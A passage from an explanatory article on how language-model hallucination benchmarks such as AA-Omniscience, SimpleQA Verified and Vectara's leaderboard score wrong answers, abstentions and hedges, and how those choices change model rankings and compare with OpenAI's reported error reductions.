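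A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If p is the chance of being right and λ the number of points lost for an error, then:

Expected score for answering = p − λ × (1 − p)

Expected score for abstaining = 0

Answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than λ ÷ (1 + λ). With no penalty, any guess is worthwhile. With a penalty of one point, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is more than 75% sure. In the example, a one-point penalty makes the expected score for guessing −0.4.

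The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. Here are four models' results on the original version, rescored.

| Model | No penalty | One point per error | Three points per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 43 | −5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 43 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 21 | −54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 42 | 28 |

With one point deducted per error, Fable, Astra and Argon are practically tied, since chance alone could move each score by about two points. But Fable gives three times as many wrong answers as Argon, and Argon leaves far more questions unanswered. Someone checking a drug dose might reasonably prefer the last column, while someone looking for a case to read in full might prefer the first.

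Kalai and colleagues propose that ordinary benchmarks state the penalty for wrong answers in their instructions, so that a model can determine how sure it needs to be before answering. The AA-Omniscience prompt does this only in part, because it includes the rule that abstaining is better than being wrong but not by how much. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure therefore loses points even though it is following the instructions.

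Because the benchmark penalizes wrong answers, a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that even the model that abstained most often attempted 42% of the questions.

The hallucination rate can penalize a model for learning more. A model with roughly Fable 5.2's results would answer 790 of 1,000 questions correctly, get 120 wrong and decline 90. If it then learned the answers to ten of the questions it had declined, it would make no new errors, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% (120 ÷ 210) to 60% (120 ÷ 200). Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its overall Intelligence Index and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The ten extra right answers would therefore add 0.10 points through accuracy and subtract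 0.14 through the hallucination rate, lowering the model's score by 0.04 points.

### Set against OpenAI's reductions

For the September releases, AA-Omniscience results are broadly consistent with OpenAI's tests on user-flagged conversations, in which Astra and GPT-6 Sol both made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. On AA-Omniscience, Astra gave half as many wrong answers as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol, which replaced GPT-6 Sol within days, had a hallucination rate of 54% and a net score of 42, which implies that it answered about 20% of questions incorrectly and gave 46% fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI didn't choose the benchmark's questions, these results are decent evidence that the improvement is real.

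Part of OpenAI's result may also come from the new models declining to answer more often, which accounts for most of Astra's gain on AA-Omniscience. OpenAI doesn't publish abstention rates for its factual-error tests. The same may not be true of ordinary conversations, because models with web access would have less reason to abstain.

The benchmark gives less support to the larger reductions OpenAI reported earlier in the year. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrong answers on AA-Omniscience fell by only about 15%, and the hallucination rate rose slightly, from 89% to 92%. For its high-stakes prompts, OpenAI reported in May that false claims had fallen by 52.5%, and in August that faulty responses had fallen by 68%. These comparisons involve different models. OpenAI compared versions made for everyday chat, while Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort.

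Two features of the benchmark could explain more of the gap: it has no web search, and it gives no credit for hedged answers.

The lack of search greatly affects the measured error rate. A model that can look up *Loveless v. Diehl* doesn't have to remember the county, so Sol's 38% is not an estimate of what ChatGPT users encounter. The lack of search also affects the trend, because OpenAI attributed part of the August improvement to better use of sources, which a closed-book test can't measure. The August improvement could therefore be real and still not show up here.

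But the lack of search doesn't explain why Sol answered so many questions wrongly when other models didn't, since none of them could search and the prompt let them say they needed more context or tools. Argon failed to give the right answer to more questions than Sol did, yet it gave a wrong one only 15% of the time. Sol's 92% reflects how readily it guesses, which could still do harm in ChatGPT when a search finds nothing useful. *HalluHard* gives some reason to doubt that search is a cure, since GPT-5.2 made unsupported legal claims about as often with it as without.

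Hedging is a more limited objection. The grading instructions include an example in which a model says it isn't aware who proposed a philosophical thought experiment, then names two candidates, one of them correct. This answer is graded as not attempted, so the model gets no credit for the correct name and would have lost nothing if both had been wrong. An openly uncertain answer therefore lowers the hallucination rate, and a model that hedged this way could not reach 92%.

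A milder hedge, such as "Probably Polk County", doesn't admit ignorance, so the grader would presumably mark it wrong. The instruction to give only the answer also discourages such hedges. In a normal chat, Sol might have expressed doubt about many of its guesses. If it had done so for half of them, its confident errors would have fallen to about 19% of questions, the same as Astra's total, but the published results don't show how likely that is. The user would still be reading a wrong answer, and OpenAI's count of responses with a factual error might still include it.

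### SimpleQA Verified and Vectara's leaderboard

SimpleQA Verified is another closed-book test of short facts. Google researchers built it in 2025 from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark, by removing duplicates and correcting wrong answers, which left 1,000 questions. Its main score, F1, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted ones answered correctly:

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

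F1 penalizes guessing less than AA-Omniscience's net score does. An extra guess raises F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so a model with an F1 of 60% benefits from guesses with only a 31% chance of being right. The results in the earlier table would give GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon F1 scores of about 60% and 63%, although Sol gave five times as many wrong answers as Argon.

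In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is good evidence that the newer model recalled more facts. The scores don't measure how often either model gave a false answer, because the same score can come from different mixtures of errors and abstentions.

The software company Vectara gives models articles to summarise and uses a detector model to check whether each summary contains anything that the article doesn't support. The resulting hallucination rate measures whether the articles support the summaries, not whether the summaries are true.

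On Vectara's first set of short articles, the hallucination rate was about 3% for GPT-4 in November 2023 and below 1% for the best models by early 2025. Vectara then switched to longer and harder documents, including some on law, medicine and finance. On these, several of the strongest reasoning models of late 2025, including GPT-5, had rates above 10%. Because the documents changed, the increase doesn't mean that models got worse at summarising. The results show that the earlier rates below 1% depended on easy material, and that a model good at difficult reasoning may still add details of its own when summarising a contract or a medical paper.
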